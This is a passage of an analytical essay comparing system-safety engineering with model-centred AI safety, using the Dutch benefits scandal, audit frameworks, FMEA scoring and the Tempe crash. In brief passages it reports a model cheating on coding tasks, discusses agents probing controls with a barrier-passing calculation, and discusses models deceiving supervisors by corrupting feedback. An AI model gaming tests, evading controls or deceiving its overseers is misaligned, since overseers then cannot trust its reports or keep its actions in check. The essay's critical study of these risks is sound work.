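Dobbe illustrates the process model with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. He writes that more than 26,000 families were falsely accused of fraud and that many fell into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. He also reports forced divorces and suicides, and concludes that AI systems "played a central role" in the harm. In the same passage he describes a court ruling on SyRI, a fraud-detection system that a reader could easily mistake for the one behind the scandal. The tax authority used a separate risk model. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief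 van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the Dutch finance ministry to parliament, describes that model in detail.

| | The tax authority's risk model | SyRI |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office | The Minister of Social Affairs and Employment, at the request of groups of public bodies |
| What it covered | Applications for housing and childcare benefits | Possible fraud and rule-breaking in benefits, tax and employment |
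| How it worked | Statistical weights learned from thousands of past cases | A secret model, which the state called a simple decision tree |
| What it produced | A list of applications for caseworkers to check | Reports marking people or companies as worth investigating |
| When it ran | April 2013 to November 2019 | Five projects from 2015 onwards, under a law in force since 2014 |
| How it ended | Managers shut it down for good in July 2020 because it did not meet data-protection rules | A court struck down the legislation in February 2020 |

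In its judgment on SyRI, The Hague District Court (2020) treated the tax authority as one of several bodies that could request a project and supply data. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the judges found it hard to imagine personal data that would not qualify. The state refused to disclose the risk model because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court ruled that the law was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify its intrusion into private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

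The judges saw a risk of discrimination, partly because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, but they did not find that discrimination had occurred. The judgment also does not support Dobbe's statement that SyRI built its profiles with "statistical learning techniques". The court said it could not verify how the system worked. It accepted as a working assumption that SyRI did not yet use deep learning or data mining, although the law allowed both.

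### The benefits office as controller

Dobbe applies the four conditions to the AI system. He says it informed decisions using illegitimate inputs, did not model the consequences for citizens, and had no safeguards. But the risk model did not determine whether anyone was entitled to a benefit. According to the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, Toeslagen awarded, paid and reclaimed childcare benefit, and supervised compliance with the rules. It makes more sense to treat Toeslagen as the controller, with caseworkers taking the actions and the risk model directing their attention.

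The Ministerie van Financiën explains that each month the model gave every pending application or change a score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05. Caseworkers checked the highest-scoring applications, and the number depended on how many staff were available. They saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. They checked each application against the law and asked for documents if something seemed wrong.

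*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits office's own study, reports that the model selected almost 93,000 applications over 80 months. Caseworkers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of these cases. That figure includes benefits they cut because a family had sent no documents or the office had failed to record them properly, so it may overstate how well the model worked as a component for finding errors.

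The controller's goal was incomplete. Toeslagen aimed to catch errors early, partly to spare families large repayments later, but no constraint limited what a check could do to a family. The office applied the law so strictly that a small error could still lead to a large repayment. Caseworkers could delay, reduce or stop a payment, so the action condition was met.

Feedback was poor. When the office lost a document, a caseworker could mistake its absence for a family's failure to prove its claim. Families filed 3,700 formal objections, about 4% of the selected applications, and 334 appeals. A low number of objections might mean that most decisions were correct, or that families did not know how to contest them.

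Toeslagen's view of the process was also too narrow. The ministry says that Toeslagen evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the results, but reflected too little on the purpose of the model and its output as a whole. Cases that the model selected became training examples, so if a caseworker wrongly cut a benefit over a lost document, that case could be used to train the model as an example of an incorrect application. Toeslagen also trained the model on randomly chosen applications, which would have reduced this effect but not removed it.

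All four kinds of control error appear in the official accounts:

- **Unsafe action:** caseworkers cut benefits because documents had not arrived or the office had not recorded them.
- **Missing action:** in a sample of childcare cases selected by the model, 221 applicants had not fully answered a request for information, but the office sent only 71 of them a reminder.
- **Wrong timing:** some new applicants waited months for their first payment, which could put them in financial difficulty.
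- **Wrong duration:** the office withheld a requested increase until the check was finished, and checks sometimes took a long time.

One constraint would have addressed most of this. Before cutting or reclaiming a benefit, Toeslagen would have had to confirm that the family had received its request and had a fair chance to answer, and any repayment would have had to be in proportion to the error. Dobbe similarly calls for due process when people dispute the system's decision. Caseworkers could not have imposed the rule on proportion themselves, because it conflicted with the office's strict reading of the law. The ministry, the courts or parliament would have had to enforce it.

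### How central was the AI?

The constraint on repayments would have applied however the office chose its cases. The evidence suggests that this matters, because the model may have selected only a minority of victims. According to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, the model selected more than 80,000 people, of whom about 5,500, or 7%, are officially recognised victims of the scandal. Even if all 5,500 belonged to the families in Dobbe's figure of 26,000, they would make up only about a fifth of it. This fraction is rough because the two counts come from different years, and the overlap between selected people and victims does not prove that selection caused the harm.

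Staff at the benefits office also compared 1,200 cases selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks, and two outside professors reviewed the work. They found no sign that caseworkers had treated the model's cases more harshly. Among applicants in the childcare sample who had not fully answered, 32% of those selected by the model got a reminder, compared with 7% of those from other checks.

The comparison is limited because the housing-benefit group proved unsuitable and the childcare group consisted of families whom the office had also labelled high-risk for receiving large benefits. The study can therefore show that the model's cases fared no worse than other suspected cases, but not that being selected was harmless, since families who were not selected faced no such check.

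The model distributed the checks unfairly. It counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk, which the data protection authority judged discriminatory in 2020. Dobbe calls this "ethnicity", which is not quite accurate, because the model scored Dutch dual nationals the same as people with only Dutch nationality. A second indicator, based on age and the citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigmatisation.

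A second constraint, that nationality must not affect a person's chance of being checked, would have dealt with this. Work on fairness in models aims at such constraints, but they would have changed which families the office checked, not how harshly it treated them. The official evidence therefore weakens Dobbe's claim that AI was central to the harm but supports his broader argument that safety depends on the whole system.

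He also writes that the hazards "would have been naturally identified" if the model of the process had included its human side. This is easy to say in hindsight, and in one respect somebody did identify the hazard, but nobody had both the power and the will to act on the warning. In 2013 the deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator and, after Toeslagen explained it, concluded that the rules were not discriminatory by design but could be in effect. Toeslagen kept the indicator in the childcare model until October 2018, then removed it because it no longer predicted errors well.

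*Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* is a later, more systematic analysis of a similar model, which a major Dutch city had used to detect welfare fraud. It uses system-safety methods to identify five types of hazard that could have followed the model's introduction. This analysis was also retrospective, so it cannot show whether officials would have found the hazards in advance.

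### Operators, software and drift

Leveson bases her lesson about operators on the fact that people rarely follow procedures exactly. Dobbe explains that they may be short of time, respond to incentives, or know from experience how to do the job better than the designer expected. After an accident, an investigator can label any such departure an error, and a manager can then cite it as a reason to replace the operator with a machine. A person assigned to check an AI system can also be blamed for failures they could not control.

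Leveson gives three principles for designing work around human error, and each would have helped at the benefits office. The first is redundancy, or more than one path to a safe result. When a letter was lost, a phone call could have saved a family's benefit, but caseworkers tried to phone in only 140 of the 1,200 sampled cases. The second is incremental control. The office would have reduced a payment in steps before stopping it. The third is error tolerance. A waiting period before any repayment would have given staff time to notice and reverse a mistake.

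In her lesson about software, Leveson also argues that most serious accidents involving it come from flawed requirements, and few from coding errors. Dobbe blames this partly on outsourcing, which separates programmers from the people who understand the process. He also worries that cloud platforms that bundle many services may leave public bodies dependent on software whose safety requirements they cannot set. STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, includes software among the sources of hazard. An analyst asks how each control action could go wrong in the four ways described above.

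Even a well-designed system can become more dangerous with use. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen found that organisations under pressure to save money tend to let their defences decay, and that this drift is predictable enough to manage. Dobbe recommends audits, accident investigations and systems for reporting problems. He notes that people avoid reporting systems that are confusing, that lead to no follow-up, or that might be used against them.

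Use of the Dutch risk model drifted from its original purpose. Toeslagen built it to find applications with errors, but the parliamentary inquiry found that officials had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud. They also used the scores for more than selecting applications, including sharing them in joint investigations with other public bodies. The accounting firm PwC found in 2023 that this sharing had not directly led to cuts in benefits, but the sharing took the model further from the purpose its designers had tested it for.

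### The 737 MAX and the problem of blame

Aviation is Dobbe's main example of a good safety culture, but that industry-wide culture did not prevent unsafe decisions at Boeing. Two of the company's 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to faulty sensor data by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Dobbe traces the crashes to competition, which led Boeing to fit new engines to an existing design and bypass checks on how they would affect the automation.

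A US House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes attributed them to several causes rather than one: faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration. The committee traced the failure through several levels of the control structure, as Leveson's approach does, but it also identified who failed at each level.

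The claim that blame is the enemy of safety poses a difficulty for FAccT. Accountability is part of its name, and many of its researchers study people who want someone to answer for the harm done to them. If responsibility always belongs to "the system", a company or ministry can use system safety as an excuse. Dobbe calls this reading a misinterpretation and responds with "just culture", an idea developed by the safety researcher and pilot Sidney Dekker.

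The reasoning is that people who fear punishment hide their mistakes, so nobody else can correct them. Dekker wants an organisation to settle in advance how it will judge a risky act, not to excuse everyone, and to keep that process separate from performance reviews and open to appeal. The organisation must then decide who takes part, including people who know the work, and who chooses them, so that managers do not simply impose the result.

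These steps protect employees and may be enough for a nurse or pilot who reports an error, but they give no role to a family whose benefit has stopped. Elsewhere in the chapter, Dobbe says that vulnerable people should have a say and that audits should include those affected. Their participation can improve the next system, but it does not return money or establish that the government acted unlawfully.

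The Dutch study of the risk model shows a drawback of leaving blame out. The benefits office asked its reviewers to record what caseworkers had done without judging those choices, much as is recommended in just culture. This made procedures easier to compare, but readers could not tell from the study whether the selection or the decision in any individual case had been right, which is what an affected family would want to know.

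When a safety investigation doesn't assign blame, other institutions have to decide who is liable. In US transport, the NTSB investigates accidents and the courts decide liability. The National Academies note that many safety-critical applications operate under both government oversight and liability regimes, so learning and liability can coexist. In the Dutch case, the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million in 2021, partly for using nationality in the risk model. The fine held the organisation responsible rather than individual caseworkers. A separate agency handles the recognition of victims.

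Just culture is therefore a good answer for people inside an organisation but an incomplete one for everyone else. The two purposes can also conflict, because a frank internal report may be the evidence a victim needs in court. Dobbe does not say who should have access to such reports.

### What Dutch public bodies said

Delfos, Zuiderwijk and three colleagues, including Dobbe, looked for these ideas among people who work with machine learning in Dutch government in *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (2024). They interviewed twelve professionals at ten organisations, half from bodies that use such systems and half from bodies that supervise them. They asked broad questions about risks and ways to reduce them, and the interviewees were not experts in system safety.

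The interviewees recognised much of what Leveson describes. Delfos and colleagues grouped the interviewees' concerns into five risk factors: organisational complexity, an underdeveloped safety culture, lack of knowledge, poor data and algorithms, and system complexity. In one case, a citizen kept receiving wrong decisions because one organisation had misunderstood data that another had supplied. The people involved discovered the mistake only when they all met.

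Several interviewees confirmed that blame is a problem. One said that those who try hardest to be transparent are "punished most", and that the political reaction to one mistake was still discouraging openness four years later. A supervisor said that checklists make people "stop thinking" about safety. These accounts complicate the demand for transparency, since publicity can make officials less willing to discuss their errors. Delfos and colleagues recommend moving towards a just culture but admit there is no simple solution.

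Four elements of system safety were missing or underdeveloped in the interviews: explicit safety goals and constraints, attention to wider causes during design, a worked-out control structure, and awareness that systems tend to drift towards higher risk. National oversight had a similar gap in its control structure. Parliament had made the data protection authority the country's "algorithm watchdog" without extending its legal powers, and it remained unclear how the various supervisors divided their responsibilities. TU Delft's *How system safety can make Machine Learning systems safer* advises organisations to decide which accidents they want to prevent before designing a system.

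The study is weaker as a test of the theory. Delfos and colleagues took their first set of categories from Leveson's work, then counted matching concerns as support for the theory. When a concept did not come up, they treated its absence as a gap in the professionals' thinking, so almost any set of interviews would have favoured the theory. They acknowledge that their method cannot show that systems theory is the best or only approach. They also recorded what people said without inspecting any systems, and an organisation may have safety constraints that its staff do not mention when asked about risks in general.

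Some interviewees described citizens as controllers who could help keep these systems in check. Delfos and colleagues call this unrealistic under present conditions, because citizens have no insight into the risks, do not understand how the systems work, and lack the means to prevent harm.

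## Audits, systems that do not work, and practitioners' use of safety engineering

Dobbe began with Leveson's theory and looked for tools to put it into practice. Other researchers in the fairness and accountability community started from the tools, taking checklists, audits and failure analysis from older industries and asking whether a technology company could use them before releasing a product. These researchers, several of whom worked at Google, wrote mainly about the companies that build AI systems. Raji worked in both groups.

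### An audit before release

The ACLU tested Rekognition when it was already on sale. Outside audits of AI usually come this late, and outsiders seldom see the training data or the decisions behind a system. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a company's own employees audit a system while their colleagues are still building it. The auditors check it against the company's declared ethical principles, and their findings can lead managers to abandon the system.

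The framework borrows from three industries. Aerospace engineers use checklists, analyse possible failures in advance, and trace each part of a design back to the requirement it serves. US law requires medical device manufacturers to document every stage of development in a "design history file" and to show that the design suits the device's intended use. The intended use determines how much scrutiny the device gets. The same algorithm might be harmless for finding cats in photographs but dangerous for finding tumours. Raji and her co-authors borrow from finance the internal auditor's access to a company's staff, records and outsourced operations.

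The audit has five stages, whose initials give it the name SMACTR.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the system is for and whom it could harm | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who is building it and how | Stakeholder map, report on interviews with staff |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records | Checklist, descriptions of the data and the model |
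| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results, chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles | Plan for repairs, design history file, final report |

Leveson's influence is clearest in the interviews. Raji and colleagues cite her observation that decisions can each be correct in their own setting and still cause a failure when they interact. An engineer who chooses a dataset may not know how another team will use the model, so the auditors have to talk to both the engineer and that team. They also adopt her distinction between the designer's understanding of a system and the user's.

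Two imaginary products illustrate the audit. One is a seemingly harmless photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The audit finds that it would work badly for some people with autism and people from cultures with different customs about smiling. The company can fix this with more varied training data and a way to turn the feature off. The other product screens reports of child abuse. A missed case could end in a child's death, and a false alarm could separate a family. Given these risks, the company might stop the project.

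These examples illustrate the procedure but do not test it, because the same people invented the products and the findings. The framework's main weakness is that a company auditing itself against its own principles can pass by adopting vague ones, and Raji and her co-authors acknowledge that critics find many such principles vague. They also admit that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and that internal audits in aviation and medicine are only one part of a larger system of required checks. A company that copied only the audit would have a weaker safety control structure than those industries.

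### Scoring possible failures

The audit relies on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used on the space shuttle and in US nuclear plants. An analyst lists what each part of a system, or each step of a process, is supposed to do, and then how it could go wrong. For each failure, the analyst rates the severity of the effect, how often the cause is likely to occur, and how hard the failure would be to detect. Each rating runs from 1 to 10, and their product is the risk priority number:

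risk priority number = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection.

The third rating, commonly labelled "detection", is easy to reverse by mistake because engineers normally give a 10 to the failure that is least likely to be detected (PTC, *RPNs*). *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) uses the clearer label "difficulty of detection".

Suppose an auditor scores two failures of the imaginary child-abuse tool.

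| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool gives a low score to a child in danger | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| The tool raises so many alarms that staff fall behind | 5 | 6 | 4 | 120 |

The backlog ranks first, although the other failure, a missed child, could kill. The problem is that the score multiplies ratings that only show order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but the scale doesn't establish that it is twice as bad, so Quality Digest calls the multiplication invalid. If the team had labelled its worst grade 15 instead of 10, the order of severity would be unchanged, but the missed child would score 150 and move to the top.

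Multiplying the ratings can also give very different failures the same score. A rare catastrophe rated 10, 2 and 5 scores 100, and so does a frequent nuisance rated 2, 10 and 5. According to Sensemore's *fmea rpn calculator*, a newer car industry handbook replaces the multiplication with a lookup table based on all three ratings, so that low ratings elsewhere cannot cancel out a high severity.

The 2020 audit avoids the worst of this problem because its chart of ethical risks combines only likelihood and severity, and grades each risk as high, medium or low. The grades still depend on someone's estimate of how likely a new kind of harm is, and there may be no data to base that estimate on.

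### Products that do not work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that much debate about AI skips the earlier question of whether the product works at all. From a public database of over 800 AI controversies, they selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. They sorted these failures into four classes and ten types.

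| Class | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Impossible in concept; impossible in practice | Judging criminality from a face; predicting crime from distorted police records |
| Engineering failures | Poor design; poor implementation; missing safety features | A smoke alarm that people could switch off by accident with a wave of the hand |
| Failures after release | Changed conditions; deliberate attack; unforeseen use | Las Vegas police running "non-suitable" photos in almost half of their face searches in one year |
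| Communication failures | False or overstated claims; misrepresented abilities | "AI" accounting software whose work was mostly done by human accountants |

In one case of poor design, a testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sat English exams for somebody else. It classified 58% of 58,459 British tests as invalid, and the Home Office began cancelling visas without the expertise to check the results. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the tests classified as invalid, between about 340 and 10,200 accusations were wrong.

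Raji and colleagues find that even critics of AI, including those in their own community, assume that it works. Fairness researchers often look for a compromise between fairness and accuracy, which presumes that the original model was accurate enough to be useful. Audits of hiring software usually check whether it selects each protected group at a similar rate, but rarely whether it identifies good employees. A program that chose applicants by tossing a coin would, on average, pass the first check.

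The argument has a legal advantage because discrimination can be difficult to prove, whereas US law already prohibits deceptive claims about products and lets buyers sue over goods that are unfit for their ordinary purpose. Raji and her co-authors write that "regulatory authority is easy to find" when a product fails, but they also note that no US product-liability verdict had ever been based on defective software.

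The hard choices framework presents Rekognition's confidence threshold as a value decision. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* instead treats the dispute as misrepresentation, because Amazon promoted lower thresholds in its publicity and put its advice to raise them in manuals that users did not read. The misrepresentation reading fits the case better, since neither side defended the default for police work.

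But whether a system "works" can depend on who is judging it. The testing company's software may have worked well for an official who wanted to catch every cheat and badly for an honest student. Raji and her co-authors concede that expectations differ between stakeholders, and describe the design choices behind a model as normative. Their claim that functionality is easier to measure is therefore strongest for extreme cases, such as a face-recognition pilot in New York with a reported error rate of 100%.

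The 283 cases show how varied the failures are, but not how common they are, because the database collects controversies and the selection kept only those that involved a failure. Some of the descriptions are also unreliable. For example, the paper repeats the mistake of presenting Uber's safety culture as an official probable cause of the Tempe crash.

Raji and her co-authors call the fear of losing control of an intelligent machine "extremely premature", reasoning that a system has to work before it can work too well. This was a judgement about the technology of 2022, and the reasoning is also weak, because a system can be very capable and still fail to do what its user wants. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, failed some of METR's coding tasks by cheating, which took skill. Evidence that some products work poorly therefore does not count against the possibility of overly capable agents.

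The functionality argument has since spread beyond its original community. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists product functionality among the risks from malfunctions and includes a taxonomy of functionality problems. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a design tool. They analysed 774 AI cases and produced seven charts that help a team compare, before building a system, the performance a task requires with what a model can realistically achieve.

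### What thirty practitioners thought

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked 30 people in technology companies whether they would use safety engineering. The study appeared at a leading human-computer interaction conference in 2023. The interviewees worked at six companies and dealt with the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers.

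Each interview lasted about an hour. After questions about the interviewee's current work, the interviewer spent about five minutes explaining FMEA, using a car tyre as the example, and ten minutes discussing it. The interviewer did the same for STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, using a new surgical technique as the example. The order of the two methods alternated between interviews. Interviewees then talked through how they would apply each method to a system they had already assessed.

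Their existing practices were inconsistent. Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, but only some teams used them where they were voluntary. People also disagreed about what to look for. One product manager said that sociologists think in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure.

Interviewees strongly agreed that FMEA and STPA would both give this work a useful structure. FMEA was more familiar, and some already used similar exercises, but it gave them no systematic way to think about how people interact with a system. Many liked STPA because it starts with the people affected and what they stand to lose. One researcher said it helped an evaluator see "multiple points of intervention". Others found it hard to decide where the system ended, and an ethicist warned that any diagram of a system replaces social life with inadequate proxies.

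The biggest obstacles were in the companies. Product teams were rewarded for launches, so they didn't welcome reviews that might cause delays. Ethics staff often lacked the authority to act on their findings, the time to build suitable test data, and contact with people outside their own country and profession. One product manager said the two methods, STPA and FMEA, were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". STPA would need more cooperation between teams than FMEA, and interviewees wanted concrete evidence that it worked before they tried it. They also doubted that either method could handle a model with no defined use.

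Rismani and colleagues describe these answers as first impressions, which is all the study can support. Nobody completed a full analysis, so the interviews cannot show that either method finds hazards that existing reviews miss. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own contacts and through referrals from other interviewees. People whose job is to assess ethical risk have a reason to welcome a more formal procedure, and the study included only two of the engineers who would have to change their work. The account of company incentives is more convincing because interviewees described problems they met every day.

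The paper's explanation of FMEA also reverses the third rating, detection. It gives higher scores to failures that are more likely to be detected, but treats a higher product of the three ratings as a higher risk. If interviewees heard this version, the method would have ranked obvious failures above hidden ones. The paper does not mention anyone objecting, which may be because interviewees could absorb little in five minutes.

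Later work applied the methods instead of asking about them. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Delos Santos and Moon (2023) applied both methods to text-to-image systems at three points from data processing to use, and found a broad range of failures and hazards with social and ethical consequences. This shows that trained researchers can get results from the methods. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) still found only a handful of examples of STPA applied to AI.

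### Is failure analysis too narrow?

Leveson and Dobbe's objection to component-level thinking should also apply to FMEA, because it is a reliability method. An analyst considers one function at a time and asks how it could fail. If an accident arises from interactions between parts that all work as specified, the analyst's list of failures may not include any of them.

The Mars Polar Lander complicates this objection. Its touchdown sensors had to report contact with the ground, and an obvious failure would be to report contact before it happened. The engines would then shut down early, an effect of the highest possible severity. An FMEA could therefore have listed the event that probably destroyed the lander. The experts who reviewed the landing did list it, so in this case the organisation's response was a bigger problem than the list.

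The Dutch benefits scandal supports the objection more strongly. An analyst examining only the risk model would list wrongly selected families as a failure and rate its severity. If the only effect is that a caseworker looks at an application, the severity is low. To see that the check could cost a family its income, the analyst would need to know about the lost letters, the missing reminders and the strict reading of the law. STPA leads the analyst to ask about these things because it requires mapping the caseworkers, the office and its feedback before looking for unsafe actions.

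An analyst could also apply FMEA to the whole process of checking an application, including steps such as "post the letter" and "record the reply". The objection is therefore much weaker against an FMEA of the procedure around the model than against an FMEA of the model itself, where it is decisive. Even the wider version considers failures one at a time, so it can miss problems caused by a combination of steps that each work as intended. The interviews and impact assessments in the 2020 audit partly compensate by showing the analyst what surrounds the model.

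Neither method can settle whether anyone should automate a particular judgement. Rismani and her co-authors give the example of software that classifies people by gender, which an analyst could make slightly safer without answering that question.

### Six lessons from old disasters

The sharpest criticism of this practical work has come from some of the people who did it. Andrew Smart was a lead author of the 2020 audit framework, and both he and Joshua Kroll worked on the interview study. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, July 2026) described "model-focused auditing and documentation practices" as risk-reduction rituals that nobody has validated. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model separates two groups of cases, such as harmful and harmless ones. The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, to make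 the point that no score on a component can make a harmful system safe.

They list six lessons from past disasters that they say AI developers have not learned.

| Lesson | Past cases | What they see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger, Three Mile Island | Companies treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives override caution | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a launch |
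| Permanent rush uses up safety margins | Chernobyl, the submarine USS *Scorpion* | Companies race to release models |
| Managers discourage bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Companies sideline research on harm |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl, computer-security failures | Developers rely on filters and on certifying models |
| Organisations pass responsibility down | The Tempe crash, Air France 447 | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

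The evidence for the disasters comes from existing histories and investigations, some very detailed. Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, for example, describes how NASA came to treat worsening signs of trouble as normal because nothing had yet gone wrong. A few engineers warned repeatedly against launching in the cold, but NASA and its contractor launched anyway.

Kroll and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, which limits what the cases can prove. Many organisations work in a rush, reward growth and dislike bad news without causing a disaster. To show that these habits raise the risk, a researcher would have to compare organisations that had accidents with similar ones that did not. Each case also allows more than one reading. Kroll and colleagues use Chernobyl as an example both of design flaws that officials ignored and of components that worked as their designers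 imagined. The two readings are compatible if a part met a bad specification, but then "safe component" is the wrong name for it. Under the same heading, they include a faulty security update that shut down computers around the world, which looks more like a defective component.

There is less evidence about AI, and it varies from lesson to lesson. A well-documented case of underestimated risk is a hospital model that used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Black patients in the US receive less care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers were worried about bias. The evidence that bad news is suppressed is testimony by Frances Haugen, a former employee, that Facebook ignored its own research on teenagers' mental health. The argument about incentives and rush relies on a general description of the industry, without an example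 of an AI accident that either one caused. Interviews by Rismani and her co-authors support the point about incentives, but not the link between incentives and accidents.

They also warn against assuming that adopting their remedies is enough. A company can appoint an official critic, but experiments on group decisions found that an assigned devil's advocate has little effect if the others see the dissent as a formality. A critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some power over the decision. They say documentation likewise helps if people use it to settle requirements and investigate failures, but it can also obscure risks with too much paperwork. They add that researchers have hardly studied whether the many competing forms of AI documentation make systems any safer.

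Kroll and his co-authors consider Leveson's methods promising but leave open whether they will transfer to systems that learn their behaviour from data. They also worry that people will take a completed analysis, especially a very detailed one, as proof that a system is safe. Dobbe, who applied the methods to the Dutch benefits scandal, was more confident in them.

Kroll and his co-authors take their most practical example from the technology industry. Large online services employ reliability engineers who agree an "error budget" with management in advance. A service that promises 99.9% availability can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, the engineers can delay new features, and a manager who overrides them has to accept a formal review. Kroll and his co-authors stress that this is a way of managing reliability, which accepts some failure, and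 that it works because managers commit before the pressure to launch begins. Companies accept the arrangement because they lose customers when a service goes down. If a harm falls on people who are not customers, such as a family whose benefit stops, the paper's authors expect that someone outside the company, for example a regulator, will have to impose the commitment.

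## Do accidents come from the model or from the organisations around it?

Both sides accept that the model and the organisations around it matter. Dobbe and colleagues call technical work necessary, and Amodei and colleagues supported research on policy. The two sides differ on which to change first. Agent-centred researchers would start by training a model that does not attempt harmful things, while system-safety engineers would start with the constraints around the model, because these can protect people whichever model a company installs.

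They also differ on how far anyone can trust those constraints. The controls at Bhopal had to withstand heat, water and neglect, but not a deliberate search for weaknesses. Many AI safety researchers expect capable agents to do something like such a search, because a control may keep an agent from its objective. If they are right, years without a failure are weak evidence that a control will hold, because it may never have been tested in this way.

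Suppose each agent that tries to pass a barrier has a 1% chance of succeeding. If 700 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. Training that leaves only seven of them trying cuts this to about 7%, and so does a stronger barrier that lowers each agent's chance to 0.01%. The choice between them therefore depends on which improvement a company can actually make and whether it will last. Agents that share what they learn would succeed more often than this calculation assumes.

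### A two-way test

One way to judge whether an accident came from the model or the organisation is to ask if the harm would still have happened with a different model in the same organisation, and then with the same model in a different organisation. Here the model is the trained software, and the organisation is everything around it while it runs, including its tasks, instructions, network connections, monitoring and staff.

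| Would a better model alone have prevented the harm? | Would a better organisation alone have prevented it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Repair the model |
| No | Yes | Repair the organisation |
| Yes | Yes | The harm needed both faults, so either repair would have worked |
| No | No | Either fault was enough, so both need repair |

In the Dutch benefits scandal, a fairer risk model would not have made the office treat families less harshly, so the organisation needed to change. In the Tempe crash, either Uber's later software or an attentive operator could probably have prevented the accident. When a change to either the model or the organisation could have prevented an accident, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of it the model caused.

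The test is useful only if somebody could have made the change at the time, because in theory a perfect model would prevent every accident, and so would a company that never ran its models. The test also shows where a repair would have worked, but not who was responsible. Organisations train models, so a fault in the model may result from a decision somebody made months earlier.

### Structural risk and Leveson's influence inside AI safety

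Some people who worked on AI safety and governance made part of this critique themselves. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected to sorting the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse, because both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a system misbehaves or a person abuses it. They added a third category, "structural risk", which arises when a technology changes people's incentives, or when those incentives change how people build the technology.

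Their examples include nuclear deterrence. If AI helped one country locate another's missiles and submarines, the second country could no longer be sure of its ability to retaliate, and might strike early in a crisis. This could happen without any malfunction or misuse of the software. They also traced the car's restricted braking in the Tempe crash to the pressure engineers felt to impress a new chief executive.

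This is close to Leveson's view that a chain of events is a poor explanation of an accident. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structure to the existing list of perspectives and kept technical accidents as a separate category, whereas for Leveson every accident has a structural explanation. Their analysis also deals mainly with competition between companies and states, and provides no method for finding hazards in a particular system.

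Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika draw directly on Leveson in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide for machine-learning researchers who want to reduce existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They warn against looking for a single root cause, and list competitive pressure and a weak safety culture among the factors that make accidents more likely. They also recommend building safety in early.

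Most of the research they propose is still about models, such as making them cope with unusual inputs, detecting hidden behaviour, and training them not to seek power. Even their category of "systemic safety" consists largely of using machine learning to improve the models' surroundings, for example by strengthening computer security. They had a reason to focus on models, because their list of hazards includes models that deceive their supervisors. A safety control structure depends on feedback. Leveson's engineers usually worry about feedback that is wrong because a sensor is faulty, whereas a deceptive model would corrupt the feedback because it benefits from doing so.

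### Macrae's five sources of risk

Carl Macrae studies organisational safety at Nottingham University Business School. For *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), he analysed 48 public documents about the Tempe crash: 18 from the federal investigation, seven from Uber, and 23 press reports. He labelled every factor that the documents connected with the crash, then compared and merged the labels into 24 patterns in five domains.

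| Domain | Source of the risk | Example from Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Parts of the system that depend on one another | New software could go onto public roads without passing a defined set of track tests |
| Organisational | Supervision, expertise and rules | The company had no overall safety plan for its road tests |
| Technological | What the machine can and cannot do | The software reportedly gave up control every one to three miles |
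| Epistemic | Gaps in what people know | Staff reportedly took days to review near misses, including a car that drove on the pavement |
| Cultural | Shared beliefs, habits and pressures | Staff reportedly had no authority to ground the cars over a safety concern |

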